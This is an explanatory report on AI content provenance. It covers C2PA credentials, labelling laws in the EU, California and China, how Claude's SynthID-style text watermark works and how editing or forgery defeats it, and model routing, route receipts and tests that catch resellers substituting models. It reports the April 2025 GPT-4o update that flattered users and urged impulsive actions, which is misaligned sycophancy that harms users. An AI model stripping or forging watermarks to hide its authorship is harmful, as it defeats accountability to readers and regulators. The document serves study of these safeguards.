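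Revocation also works only if validators check for it. Golaszewski and colleagues report that Nikon revoked the certificate for Horshack's camera in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's Inspect tool still marked the signature on his AI image as valid. Another validator marked it as invalid, and neither showed that the certificate had been revoked. In October 2026 the UK government began a trial of Content Credentials on its own material. Government Communications' *Content Credentials* directs the public to Adobe's Inspect to check them.

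C2PA made checking for revoked certificates optional out of concern for privacy. The only method it permits is to ask an online service about a particular certificate, and the request could reveal to the service what someone is viewing. Golaszewski and colleagues would prefer validators to download whole lists of revoked certificates, which would reveal much less, but C2PA forbids this. The lists seem better for both privacy and security.

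Golaszewski and colleagues found that an attacker could replace the trusted timestamp on a signed file without detection. They also describe a picture from an Arizona government pilot that passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. According to C2PA's specification, however, a photo's manifest will "remain valid indefinitely". The researchers call C2PA promising, but advise against relying on it yet for journalism or legal evidence.

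### What viewers make of the records

Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023) tested how people use provenance records in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*. They showed 595 people in the US and UK a mock Twitter feed and asked how much they trusted each picture or video and how much they believed the claim beside it. The participants then saw the same feed with provenance information and answered again.

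The records often made people doubt deceptive media, especially when they revealed that somebody had combined several pictures. But they also made some people's judgments of honest media less accurate. Trust fell further when the record was incomplete or invalid, and some participants disbelieved honest content because they confused the state of the record with the truth of the picture. Changing the icons and wording had no significant effect. The experiment is three years old and people may be more familiar with such records now, but the audits suggest that gaps remain common.

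A plain AI label can lead people to doubt true claims and believe false ones. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which participants saw posts that paired true or false claims with human-made or AI-generated images. According to LeeYouk's summary, labels made people less likely to believe false claims with AI images, but also more sceptical of true claims with labelled images and more willing to believe false claims with human-made ones. The charity's picture could therefore make the man doubt a flood that happened, while an old photograph from another country might convince him of a false claim.

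An attacker could discredit a real photo, of a flood for example, by using an AI tool to change one small corner of it and letting the platform add the label. Young and colleagues call this a reversal attack. They recommend that validators show where the edits are in the picture, and that platforms let users download the full manifest.

LeeYouk tried giving viewers much more detail, including the purpose of the AI use, the prompts and the altered areas. Fifteen viewers each judged nine posts about the US-Iran conflict. They used the extra information, but approving of a disclosure did not consistently make them trust the image. This is sensible, because an honest account of how someone made an image doesn't prove that the event it shows happened.

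Creators have reasons not to disclose that they used AI. One of LeeYouk's interviewees used AI to extend magazine pictures to fit a page and did not disclose it because she considered the edits minor and feared that people would scroll past if she did. LeeYouk also cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less. For reasons like these, a careful designer at a charity might well delete the manifest herself.

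### Duties in California and China

California law did not require the platforms in these tests to keep the records, but it soon will. SB 942, the California AI Transparency Act, requires generators with more than a million monthly users to include a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio they produce. The disclosure must give the provider's name, the system's name and version number, the time and a unique identifier, as far as this is feasible and reasonable. AB 853, which the governor signed in the month of the Post's test, delayed these requirements from January 1 to August 2, 2026.

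AB 853 also requires large platforms, from January 1, 2027, to look for provenance data in widely used formats, tell users when it shows that AI made or substantially altered something, and let them inspect it. Platforms may not knowingly strip this data where keeping it is technically feasible. Cameras and phones first produced for sale in California from January 1, 2028, must give users the option to record origin data.

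China's labelling measures have applied since September 1, 2025. AI services must put a visible label on content that might mislead the public, and a hidden one in the file's metadata. The hidden label states that AI made the content and gives the provider's name or code and a content number. Platforms have to check for it and show one of three notices:

| What the platform finds | Notice to users |
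|---|---|
| A hidden label | AI-generated |
| No hidden label, but the user declares AI use | Possibly AI-generated |
| Neither, but other signs of AI | Suspected AI-generated |

The platform also adds its own name or code to the metadata, and the measures prohibit anyone from maliciously deleting, forging or hiding a label. An investigator can therefore see which services handled a picture. But China does not require the file to include the model version. To find the version, the investigator would have to send the content number to the provider, which may not have kept a log.

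### WITNESS's privacy objection

WITNESS, a human rights organisation that supports provenance records, worries about rules of this kind. Its July 2026 report, *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, describes seven scenarios of harm. Masnick (2026), in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, quotes one about a documentary filmmaker. When she installed her editing software, it asked for her name and email address. By default it adds them to every file she exports, and the setting that prevents this is in an advanced menu she has never opened. She films managers confronting workers who are trying to organise and tries to send the clip anonymously to a press freedom group abroad, but the file contains her name.

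Removing a photographer's name from each file would not always protect her privacy, because someone who collected the times, places and device details from months of her published work could reconstruct her movements. Checking a credential can also leave a record of who viewed what. A government could require journalists to register before their work can receive credentials. WITNESS says this would need no change to C2PA's specification, but it considers a well-meaning regulator who doesn't understand the technology a more likely danger in the near term.

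C2PA's *Due Diligence Actions* states that C2PA workflows require no sensitive information, and lists anonymous signing, pseudonyms and redaction as protections. To redact a name, an editor deletes the assertion that contains it and declares the deletion in a new claim. The original signature still validates because the old claim contains only a hash of the deleted assertion, and readers can see that something is missing. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) describes methods, from pseudonyms to full anonymity, for cases such as a photographer who documents abuses and wants to reveal her news agency but not her name.

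These methods protect people who know they need them, but the filmmaker did not know there was anything to redact. She would be safer if the software left her name out until she chose to add it. California's law helps a little, because it does not require platforms to preserve data that could reasonably identify a particular user. But cutting a name out of a signed manifest makes it fail validation, so a platform would have to redact the name properly and sign a new manifest. Some platforms will find it easier to keep everything. At present the filmmaker has some accidental protection when she posts a clip, since most platforms delete the whole record.

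## The watermark in Claude's text and the EU rules behind it

Plain text is the hardest kind of output to keep a record attached to. An image file can hold a signed manifest, but when someone copies a paragraph into an email, only the characters move, so a mark has to be in the choice of words to survive. EU law has required providers to mark AI-generated text since August 2026, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does so with a watermark that readers can't see.

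### Article 50(2) of the AI Act

Under Article 50(2), the provider of a system that generates audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificial. The technique must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The duty took effect on August 2, 2026, but systems already on the market had until December 2, according to the law firm Freshfields' guide *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). The EU granted a much longer delay for high-risk systems. *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

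In July the European Commission (2026) published guidelines on the article. They treat text that mixes human and AI writing as synthetic, so providers must still mark it. The main exceptions are for systems that only assist with standard editing and for systems that do not substantially alter the user's input.

Article 50(4) separately covers organisations that publish AI text to inform the public. They must label the text visibly unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. The mark required by Article 50(2) is meant to be read by software and may not be visible to readers.

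### The Code of Practice

The article does not name a technique. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted, gives the details. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies. According to the European Commission, 103 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, had signed the section for providers by November 18.

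Signatories normally have to apply two marks, signed metadata and a watermark. The Code asks for less from plain text, which it calls free-form text:

| Measure | Files that can hold metadata | Plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | Required | Not required, because text can't carry it |
| Watermark | Required | Required above 200 tokens |
| Log of outputs | Optional | Optional |
| Model identifier and version | Optional | No metadata to put them in |
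| Detector open to the public | Required if the public may see the content | Provider may limit access to verified experts |

A token is a word or part of a word, and 200 tokens come to roughly 150 English words.

Even for files, the Code gives the model version low priority. It encourages providers to record the system's name, the company and the time, but leaves the model's identifier and version to their discretion. PLMJ's *Code of Conduct on the transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), another law firm's summary, lists all of these as recommended, which slightly overstates the Code's position on the identifier and version.

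Signatories also have to make their best efforts to keep any metadata marks on material that users upload, but this rule does not cover watermarks. If someone pastes Claude's text into another company's chatbot and asks for a complete rewrite, Claude's watermark will disappear with the old wording. The new version will carry the other company's watermark, if that company uses one, so a detector could find only the last model in the chain.

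A log would avoid this problem for the original text, and each entry could include the model version. The Code suggests logging for text in particular, though only as a supplement to the watermark. But a provider would have to store what its systems wrote for every user. Signatories that keep logs must therefore let users control what goes into them and how long it stays there.

### One round of SynthID-Text

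Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, according to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). Google DeepMind published the method in 2024, and *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) explains it in full.

A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and software then draws one at random. In Anthropic's example, the text so far is "The weather today was cold and", and both "overcast" and "grey" would fit. SynthID-Text leaves the model alone and changes only the draw. A simplified version with a single round works like this:

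1. The software combines a secret key with the preceding four tokens to produce a number called a seed.
2. From the seed, it computes a value of 0 or 1 for every candidate word. The values look random, but anyone with the key can compute them again.
3. It draws two candidates according to the model's probabilities. Both may be the same word.
4. It keeps the candidate with the higher value, and chooses at random if the values are equal.

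"Overcast" might have the value 1 here and 0 after a different four tokens, so the model doesn't end up favouring the word in general. But the words it writes will have the value 1 more often than they would by chance. A detector with the key recomputes the value of each word in a text and takes the average, without needing the model or the prompt.

### How much text a detector needs

In unmarked text the average should be close to 0.5. To find the average in marked text, let $p_w$ be the probability of word $w$. The chance that both draws produce the same word is the sum of the squared probabilities, $\sum_w p_w^2$. In that case there is no contest, and the value is 1 half the time. If the two words differ, at least one of them has the value 1 three quarters of the time. The expected average is therefore

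$$0.5\sum_w p_w^2+0.75\Bigl(1-\sum_w p_w^2\Bigr)=0.5+0.25\Bigl(1-\sum_w p_w^2\Bigr)$$

With two equally likely words, the squares sum to 0.5 and the average is 0.625. A detector needs enough text to tell 0.625 from 0.5, because the average of $n$ unmarked words varies by chance with a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. The last column below gives the share of marked texts that a detector would catch if it wrongly flagged at most 1% of unmarked ones.

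| Text | Expected average | Standard errors above chance | Marked texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words, two equal choices each time | 0.625 | 3.5 | About 89% |
| 50 words, two equal choices each time | 0.625 | 1.8 | About 25% |
| 200 words, squares sum to 0.95 | 0.5125 | 0.35 | About 2% |

In the third text, the model is nearly certain of every word, as when one candidate has a probability of about 97%. The detector does barely better on this text than on unmarked text. It would need 20,000 words of such predictable writing to reach 3.5 standard errors. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence about Newton's *Principia* in which the next word has to be "Mathematica", leaving no choice of word for the watermark to influence. Code has the same problem, except in its comments.

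The real method does better because it holds a tournament. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds, each with its own set of values, so every word supplies 30 pieces of evidence. The later rounds add less, however. *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the effect of one round on a word's probability:

$$p_{\text{new}}=p_{\text{old}}\,(1+g-r)$$

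Here $g$ is the word's value in that round and $r$ is the total probability of all words with the value 1. If "overcast" has the value 1 and "grey" has the value 0, then $r$ is 0.5 and the first round raises "overcast" from 50% to 75%. The second round starts from these more lopsided probabilities, so it leaves a weaker trace. *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) proves that this decline affects all existing watermarks that combine several rounds without distorting the model's probabilities. It also finds that making each round weaker can make the whole watermark easier to detect.

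The same formula explains why the watermark should not harm the writing. After other contexts, "grey" has the 1 and "overcast" the 0, so averaged over all possible seeds, each word keeps its original 50% probability. Google tested for a loss of quality on about 20 million responses from its Gemini chatbot. The share of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01% between marked and unmarked responses, well within the range expected by chance.

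### Edits and forgeries

Copying and pasting leaves the mark intact, editing weakens it, and a full paraphrase removes it completely. In the published version, each token's value depends on the four tokens before it, so replacing one token spoils the evidence for that token and the next four. Someone who replaced every fifth token would leave almost nothing to detect, even though 80% of the text was still the model's. Anthropic says its own version uses "a few words" of context, and that light editing probably won't remove the mark completely.

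Dathathri and colleagues also warn of attacks in which someone learns enough of the pattern to imitate it. A forger could then put a Claude watermark on text that Claude didn't write. A digital signature would be far harder to fake, but plain text has no place to store one.

### What a mark in Claude's text shows

Anthropic describes the result of a check as a likelihood that Claude was involved in a text at some point. The detector can't tell whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it. It also can't show that a person wrote an unmarked text, or recognise the output of another company's model. The mark contains no information about the user, the organisation or the conversation, and no sources or explanation.

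The watermark doesn't identify the model version either. *MirrorMark* (2026), a paper on watermarks that carry messages, classes SynthID's method as "zero-bit", meaning that a detector can find the mark but can't read any data from it. Anthropic could in principle give each model its own key, and the key that matched would reveal the version. But each extra key adds to the chance of a false match. With 19 keys and a 1% false-match rate for each, about 17% of unmarked texts would match at least one key. Anthropic could set stricter thresholds, but it would then miss more marked texts. The signed credentials that Anthropic attaches to image files are no more specific, since they record only that Claude helped produce or process the file.

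Suppose the hotel's contract tool ran on a current Claude model. If the manager had copied enough of the summary into the email, the watermark would probably be the only record still attached to the text in the case file. The lawyer could infer from it that Claude had probably played a part in the summary, but she already knew that. She still wouldn't know which version of Claude the tool had used, what instructions the vendor had given it, or whether the manager had uploaded the amendment.

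The watermark would not protect the sentence giving the notice period, either. The model has almost no choice of words when it copies a notice period from a contract, so the "30" would hold hardly any of the pattern. If the manager had typed "30" over a correct "90", only a handful of several hundred values would change. The detector would return nearly the same result, but a hash would have exposed the edit.

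### Models, settings and access to the detector

In early December 2026, Anthropic's help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. Every model launched since August 2 has had the watermark from launch, and Anthropic has been adding it to older models. Text that Opus 4.5 wrote in December should therefore have the watermark, but text it wrote in the spring would not.

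Text from six of the older models (Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Haiku 4.5) may not reliably carry the watermark if a developer changes temperature, top_p or top_k from its default. Temperature controls how often the software picks less likely words, while top_p and top_k restrict the choice to the likeliest ones. Anthropic gives no reason for the caveat, but low settings would weaken any watermark of this kind. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the likeliest word, which leaves no random choice for the watermark to influence. A vendor of contract summaries might well choose a low temperature because its customers want consistent answers.

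The mark applies worldwide because Anthropic has no lasting way to confine it to Europe. This includes text from Claude when customers use it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that users can't turn the mark off.

Few of the people who read Claude's text can check it for the watermark. The detector is in a private preview for regulators, the police, the media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups. Selected companies that need to check their own Claude output can also use it. Neither the hotel's lawyer nor the laundry company appears to qualify for access. Anyone can check a file's credentials with a free tool, but that doesn't help the lawyer because she has only text.

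### Proofread and translated text

The first complaint about Claude's watermark was that it marks too much. Stan (2026) objected in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* that a person who asks Claude to correct an email's grammar gets marked text back, although the law exempts grammar correction. Stan contrasted this with a publisher, who can print an article written wholly by AI without a label if a named person approves it. This comparison confuses the duty to label with the duty to watermark, because the article would need no visible label but would still contain the watermark.

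Anthropic replied the next day that the watermark applies only to words that Claude chooses. In a proofread email, nearly all the words are the writer's, and the few corrections may not be enough for the watermark to be detected. The arithmetic supports this, because a model copying out a sentence is almost certain of each word (the third row of the table above), and 200 words of such text are practically indistinguishable from unmarked text.

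The reply is less reassuring for long documents, because weak evidence adds up. A doctoral thesis that Claude had only proofread could, in principle, be long enough to show a pattern. Many people also ask Claude to do more than correct punctuation. If it "polishes" a paragraph and replaces a third of the words, Claude has chosen those words, though the writer may still think of the result as entirely her own. Anthropic acknowledges on its help page that proofread text can carry a mark.

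Translation shows the problem better than proofreading does. In May a draft of the guidelines still counted AI translations as substantive changes that needed a mark, according to the law firm Covington. The final version moved them into the exemption for standard editing, as Faegre Drinker (2026) reports. Anthropic marks them anyway, reasoning that Claude chooses every word. If a Polish journalist writes her own article and has Claude translate it into English, the published text will therefore carry the watermark at full strength, and a detector could not distinguish it from an article that Claude had made up.

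The law permits this, because an exemption allows a provider to leave text unmarked but doesn't require it. It is also hard to avoid with the present design, because Anthropic applies the watermark inside the model, and the same model translates articles and writes new ones. The Code encourages providers to mark at this level so that smaller companies that build on a model don't have to add their own watermark. Anthropic could let customers turn the watermark off for products that only translate, but a dishonest customer could then turn it off for everything else.

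A match is best read as evidence that Claude processed the words, and the practical next step is to ask the journalist for her Polish draft.

### Readers who cannot check

The other complaint is that Anthropic announced the marks without publishing a way to detect them, as Southern (2026) pointed out in August in *Anthropic To Mark Claude Text & Files Under EU AI Act Code*. Anthropic promised that a detection service would follow soon. It has partly kept that promise with the private preview, and it plans to widen access over time.

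There are good reasons for caution about an open detector. *TextSeal* (2026), a paper on another text watermark, notes that a false positive can amount to a wrongful accusation. If a university checked 10,000 essays that students had written without AI, an error rate of 1% would produce about 100 false matches. Neither Anthropic's post nor its help page gives the detector's error rate. An open detector would also help people remove the mark, as with image watermarks. The Code allows the restriction for plain text because the results may mislead, but only until more reliable detectors become standard.

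Still, the present list disadvantages some people. A university can apply to use the detector, but a student it accuses cannot run the same check on her essay. Signatories to the Code must let users download a digitally signed result that includes a hash of the text, the time and the identity of the detector. If the university shared this result with her, she could compute the hash of her own essay and confirm that the university had tested the version she handed in. She should also ask for the error rate, which the Code does not require the result to include.

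The Code also requires a provider that replaces its detector to make sure the new one can still find old marks, and a provider that closes down to hand its detector to the authorities. An investigator could therefore check a text years after it was generated, when most vendors would have deleted their logs.

### Google, OpenAI and shared detection

Google had put SynthID-Text into Gemini by October 2024, well before EU law required such marking. Dathathri and colleagues believed this was the first large-scale use of a text watermark. The United Nations University notes that Google uses SynthID marks on text, photos, audio and video, whereas Claude generates no audio or video for Anthropic to mark.

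Like Anthropic and Google, OpenAI has signed the section of the Code that commits it to watermarking plain text above 200 tokens. In August, Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) mentioned similar plans at OpenAI. All three companies also accept the Code's rules on detectors, including free access for the media, researchers and regulators.

Anthropic's detector would still not recognise text from Gemini, because the two companies use related methods but different keys. Publishing a key would make that company's watermark easy to remove or forge. According to IPTC, fact-checkers trying to identify an unknown image currently have to upload it to one provider's system after another. Text presents the same difficulty and contains fewer clues to its origin.

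Signatories have until February 2, 2027, to make their watermark detectors work together. Freshfields lists four ways to do it:

- a standard interface that sends each query to the right detector
- a signpost in the content, which anyone can read, showing which detector to use
- a shared detector that a group of signatories runs
- another solution that works about as well

A signpost suits images better than text. In plain text, it would have to be a second pattern in the words, which would need a long passage and compete with the watermark for the same few word choices. A standard interface or a shared detector seems more realistic, although either would mean trying several keys on each text. If ten companies each allowed a 1% false positive rate, nearly 10% of unmarked texts would match at least one key. The companies will have to agree on stricter thresholds for shared checks, which will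 make short texts harder to identify.

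## Which model version answered an API request

A watermark can be evidence that Claude helped write a text, but it doesn't identify the version. Programs request text through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software use another's. The response usually contains other data along with the text, often including a model name. The vendor of the hotel's contract tool would have received a model name with every summary, but might still have been unable to tell the lawyer which model version wrote hers.

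### One name, several models

*Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (Schmalbach, 2026) describes the choices that an AI platform's software makes between receiving a request and returning an answer. The simplest is choosing which model an alias refers to. Google's documentation distinguishes stable model names, which usually keep pointing to the same model, from "latest" names, which Google moves to each new release after giving notice. A company that uses a "latest" name gets improvements without changing its code, but it also gets changes it hasn't tested.

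Some platforms choose a model for each request, which is known as routing. Amazon's Bedrock, which sells access to many companies' models, can predict how well each model in a family would answer, weigh quality against cost, and return the name of the model it picked. Microsoft's router does something similar. According to its documentation, the smallest model it might choose limits how much text a request can contain, so a long contract may not fit.

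A fallback is a switch to another model when the intended one can't answer. OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, may switch models if a provider is down, has reached its rate limit or refuses a request because of its content. It charges for the model that answers and names that model in the response.

The same model version can run under different conditions. Customers can pay for a faster service tier, but OpenAI may move some of these requests to the standard tier if a customer's traffic rises too quickly. Many models also have an effort setting, which controls how much computation they use before answering. A contract summary produced at low effort could leave out an exception that the same model would include at high effort, and both summaries would be recorded under the same model name.

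### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in its chatbot ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. On April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. The next day it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

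Within a week, people using "GPT-4o" could therefore have talked to the earlier version, the update, or the update with a different system prompt. Both the rollout and the rollback were gradual, so two people could have got different versions at the same time. OpenAI had already released five major updates under that name in a year. It did not announce this update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

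About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Someone who saved a conversation from that weekend, in which ChatGPT had encouraged her to quit her job, could guess which version had answered from the date, but not from the model name. The incident involved ChatGPT, not OpenAI's API, where developers can often avoid unexpected model changes by requesting a fixed version.

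### Three faults in Claude's servers

A fixed version does not protect a customer if the fault is in the machines that run it. In August and September 2025, some of Claude's answers got worse although Anthropic had not changed the models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces this to three overlapping faults:

| Fault | Models | Dates | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | Sonnet 4 | From August 5, with a fix on September 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
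| Servers produced stray characters, such as Thai in an English answer | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | August 25 to September 2 at the latest | Not given |
| Software sometimes dropped the most probable next token | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Late August to September 12 at the latest | Not given |

An earlier notice from Anthropic, quoted by Willison (2025), had mentioned only "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. The misrouting affected a larger share of users than of requests. About 30% of those using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Even at a rate of 0.8%, a person who sent 45 requests would have about a 30% chance of at least one being misrouted, if each request were routed independently. In practice, Anthropic's routing tended to keep a conversation on the same server, so some users got bad answers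 repeatedly.

The risk also differed among the three companies selling the same model. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. The other two faults affected neither platform.

Anthropic took weeks to find the causes. Its tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. During those weeks, the model name Sonnet 4 in a response would have been accurate, but an investigator would also have needed to know which server produced each answer to separate the good ones from the bad.

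### What a route receipt records

Schmalbach proposes that providers issue a route receipt with each answer, a short record of the conditions under which their systems produced it. The receipt has ten required fields:

- the version of the receipt format, an ID for the receipt, an ID for the request, and the time
- whether the model name was fixed, a moving alias or a router
- whether a fallback occurred, and whether a safety system intervened
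- the general region where the processing took place
- whether the answer was complete
- a list of redactions

Optional fields cover the service tier, effort, tools, any shortening of the input, and the chain of providers. The fields for the model the customer requested and the model that answered are also optional, which is surprising in a proposal about routing. So a provider could issue a valid receipt that gives the type of model name as "unknown" and names no model. It would be better to require the name of the model that answered and let providers redact it.

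The best part of the design is how it handles redaction. For each field it withholds, the provider lists the reason, such as privacy, security or a trade secret, and which readers may see the field. "Not collected" is one of the permitted reasons, so an auditor can tell whether the provider is hiding a fact or never recorded it. The receipt deliberately omits the router's formulas and the model's hidden reasoning.

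The format has no field for a hash of the answer or a digital signature. If the hotel's vendor had sent the lawyer a receipt a year later, she could not have checked whether it belonged to her summary or to another request from the same day. Providers may add their own fields, and a hash would be the most useful one. They could also add the server type, which a receipt would have needed to distinguish the answers that Anthropic's routing fault affected.

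### A missing exception in a legal summary

Schmalbach tests the idea on an invented company, Northstar, which summarises contracts for lawyers. Northstar tries out its product with a model called contract-pro-latest and gets good results. After two months of normal service, a summary presents a promise to cover the other side's losses as unconditional, although the contract contains an exception.

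There are many possible causes. The search tool may have missed the clause, a fallback model that accepts less text may have answered, the model may have run out of its computing budget, or the customer may have uploaded a damaged file. Without a receipt, Northstar would have to check a different log for each cause, and could not test for some of them at all.

The receipt rules out several possible explanations. It records a complete answer, with no fallback, change of service tier or shortening of the input. It also lists the six passages the search tool retrieved, four from the contract and two from Northstar's policies. Most importantly, it shows that the alias had resolved to the April 18, 2026 version, but Northstar had tested the March 2 version.

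Northstar still has to look for the exception in the retrieved passages, particularly passage 41, and run the same request with the same passages on the March version. In the story, the newer version summarises exceptions more aggressively. But the receipt alone does not prove this, since a bad answer can follow a version change without being caused by it. If the exception had not been in any of the six passages, the March version would have missed it too.

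Northstar can then use a fixed version for this product, add a test for such exceptions, or extract them in a separate step. In another case, receipts show that some requests fell back to a smaller model when the preferred one was unavailable. Northstar turns fallback off for customers in regulated industries and keeps it for less important work.

### Four views of the same receipt

A person who asks a chatbot for a recipe doesn't want a list of service tiers, and a provider doesn't want to show attackers how its safety filters work. Schmalbach therefore gives different readers different parts of the receipt:

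| Reader | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| User | Short labels, such as "search used", "model changed" or "fallback occurred" |
| Developer | Request ID, the model version or its general class, types of tools, completion, broad reasons for any fallback |
| Administrator | Rates of fallback, changes of tier and regions across many requests |
| Auditor | The full receipt where permitted, the reasons for redactions, and the fields withheld from others |

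The scheme works well inside one company but less well along a supply chain. The hotel's vendor counts as a developer to its model supplier, so it might be told only the general class of model, and then it couldn't give the lawyer anything more specific. She needs the auditor's view, but nobody has appointed her as an auditor. The proposal would serve her better if a customer with a specific dispute could ask for the full receipt for one answer.

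### The documentation of eight platforms

Schmalbach also compared the public documentation of eight platforms and serving programs as it stood on April 29, 2026. None of them described a portable record of the whole route for each answer, but most offered pieces of one:

| Platform | Documented | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Service tier, web searches, citations | How an alias resolved, a broad record of fallbacks |
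| Anthropic API | Service tier, web searches, citations | A general record of the resolved version, the full fallback path |
| Amazon Bedrock | Service tier, the model its router chose | Tool searches, region of each request |
| Google Vertex AI and Gemini | Stable and "latest" names, effort and routing settings | A record of the route actually used |
| Microsoft Foundry | Notices about a model's lifecycle, router settings | Any route record for each answer |
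| OpenRouter | Routing settings, the fallback model that answered | Tool searches, a single combined record |
| vLLM | Settings and logs, for whoever runs the server | A portable record |
| SGLang | Settings and performance figures, for whoever runs the server | A portable record |

The survey covers what companies document, which may differ from what their systems return. Schmalbach calls the work a position paper and made no live measurements, so it does not show how often aliases switch versions or fallbacks occur. He suggests sending the same prompts to several aliases over time and logging every version change, which would be cheap.

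*LAAF* (2026), a review from August, still describes recording the model version, prompt and settings behind each output as an emerging practice without a standard format. The OpenTelemetry logging standard has fields for the model requested and the model that responded, but it mainly serves the people who operate a system.

### Resellers and false model names

A signed receipt is reliable only if the provider that issues it is honest. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, calls such a receipt "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect". A provider can save money by answering with a smaller model or a quantized copy (one that stores the weights less precisely), and could still issue receipts that name the advertised model.

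Some resellers probably do this. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) sent 55 test questions to ten commercial gateways, five times each. They had trained a classifier to recognise models by features of their answers, such as correctness and the number of reasoning steps. It identified 97% of answers from OpenAI's own API as GPT-5. At the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, the share ranged from 13% to 97% and was below 75% at four. Substitution is the obvious explanation, though a gateway that adds its own instructions could also change the answers.

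False model names can also make scientific results unreliable. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in the code behind 187 research papers. They tested 24 model offerings from three of the resellers, and 11 failed an identity check. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash got about 84% right through Google's API but about 37% through the resellers. Four of the 17 resellers have since closed, so nobody can now establish which models produced the results in papers that relied on them.

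Two proposals would make it easier to check what a gateway did. *AEX* (2026) adds a signed statement to an API response that ties the request to the output and lists any changes an intermediary made to either. Route receipts do not tie the two together. In *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (Wang and Tian, 2026), the customer approves fallbacks in advance, and protected hardware at the gateway enforces that choice and signs a final record. In a controlled test, this added less than half a millisecond to 95% of requests. Both proposals would expose a dishonest gateway, but a model provider at the end of the chain could still run a different model.

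### Comparing an API with a reference model

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, asked models to identify themselves, as a customer might. The models usually gave only their family and maker. They answered questions about their size or quantization reliably less than 5% of the time, and an instruction such as "You are LLaMA" in the system prompt often changed the family name they gave.

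Statistical tests compare many answers from the API with answers from a trusted copy of the model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, count how many tokens match, position by position, between two answers to the same prompt. If $m(P,P)$ is the average number of matches between two answers from the trusted copy, $m(Q,Q)$ the average for two answers from the API, and $m(P,Q)$ the average for one of each, the distance between the two sources is

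$$m(P,P)+m(Q,Q)-2\,m(P,Q)$$

If both sources run the same model under the same settings, the three averages are about equal and the distance is close to 0. If answers from the same source match in 12 positions on average, but answers from different sources match in only 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. To test whether chance could explain this distance, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and checks how often the distance between the shuffled groups is at least 6.

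The test detected a typical quantized or watermarked model 77% of the time, using 25 prompts and about ten answers to each. Gao and colleagues then applied it to 31 commercial offerings of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, at less than $1 each. Eleven differed from the weights Meta released.

Cai and colleagues point out that a provider could defeat such tests by recognising the test prompts and sending only those to the real model, or by using the cheaper model for just a fraction of requests. Honest differences between providers, such as a default system prompt or a penalty for repeated words, also change the answers and can make the tests unreliable.

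Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test for both difficulties. The auditor runs the claimed model on a private computer and measures how surprising each answer from the API would be if that model had written it. For an answer of $L$ tokens, the score is

$$z=\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{L}(s_t-H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{L}\sigma_t^2}}$$

Here $s_t$ is the surprise at token $t$ (minus the logarithm of its probability), $H_t$ is the expected surprise under the model at that point, and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance. Honest settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the auditor first adjusts the temperature until the batch centres on zero. Even then, a substitute model leaves a few very surprising answers. The auditor raises an alarm if more scores exceed 3 than honest settings would produce, which in these tests meant more than five to eight out of 200.

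The test wrongly flagged none of 26 honest offerings more than 7% of the time. An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in API charges. The table gives the chance of catching a provider that secretly used another model for 10% of its answers while claiming to run Qwen3.8-27B, with ordinary settings and answers of up to 400 tokens:

| Substitute | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another company | 100% |
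| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 0% |

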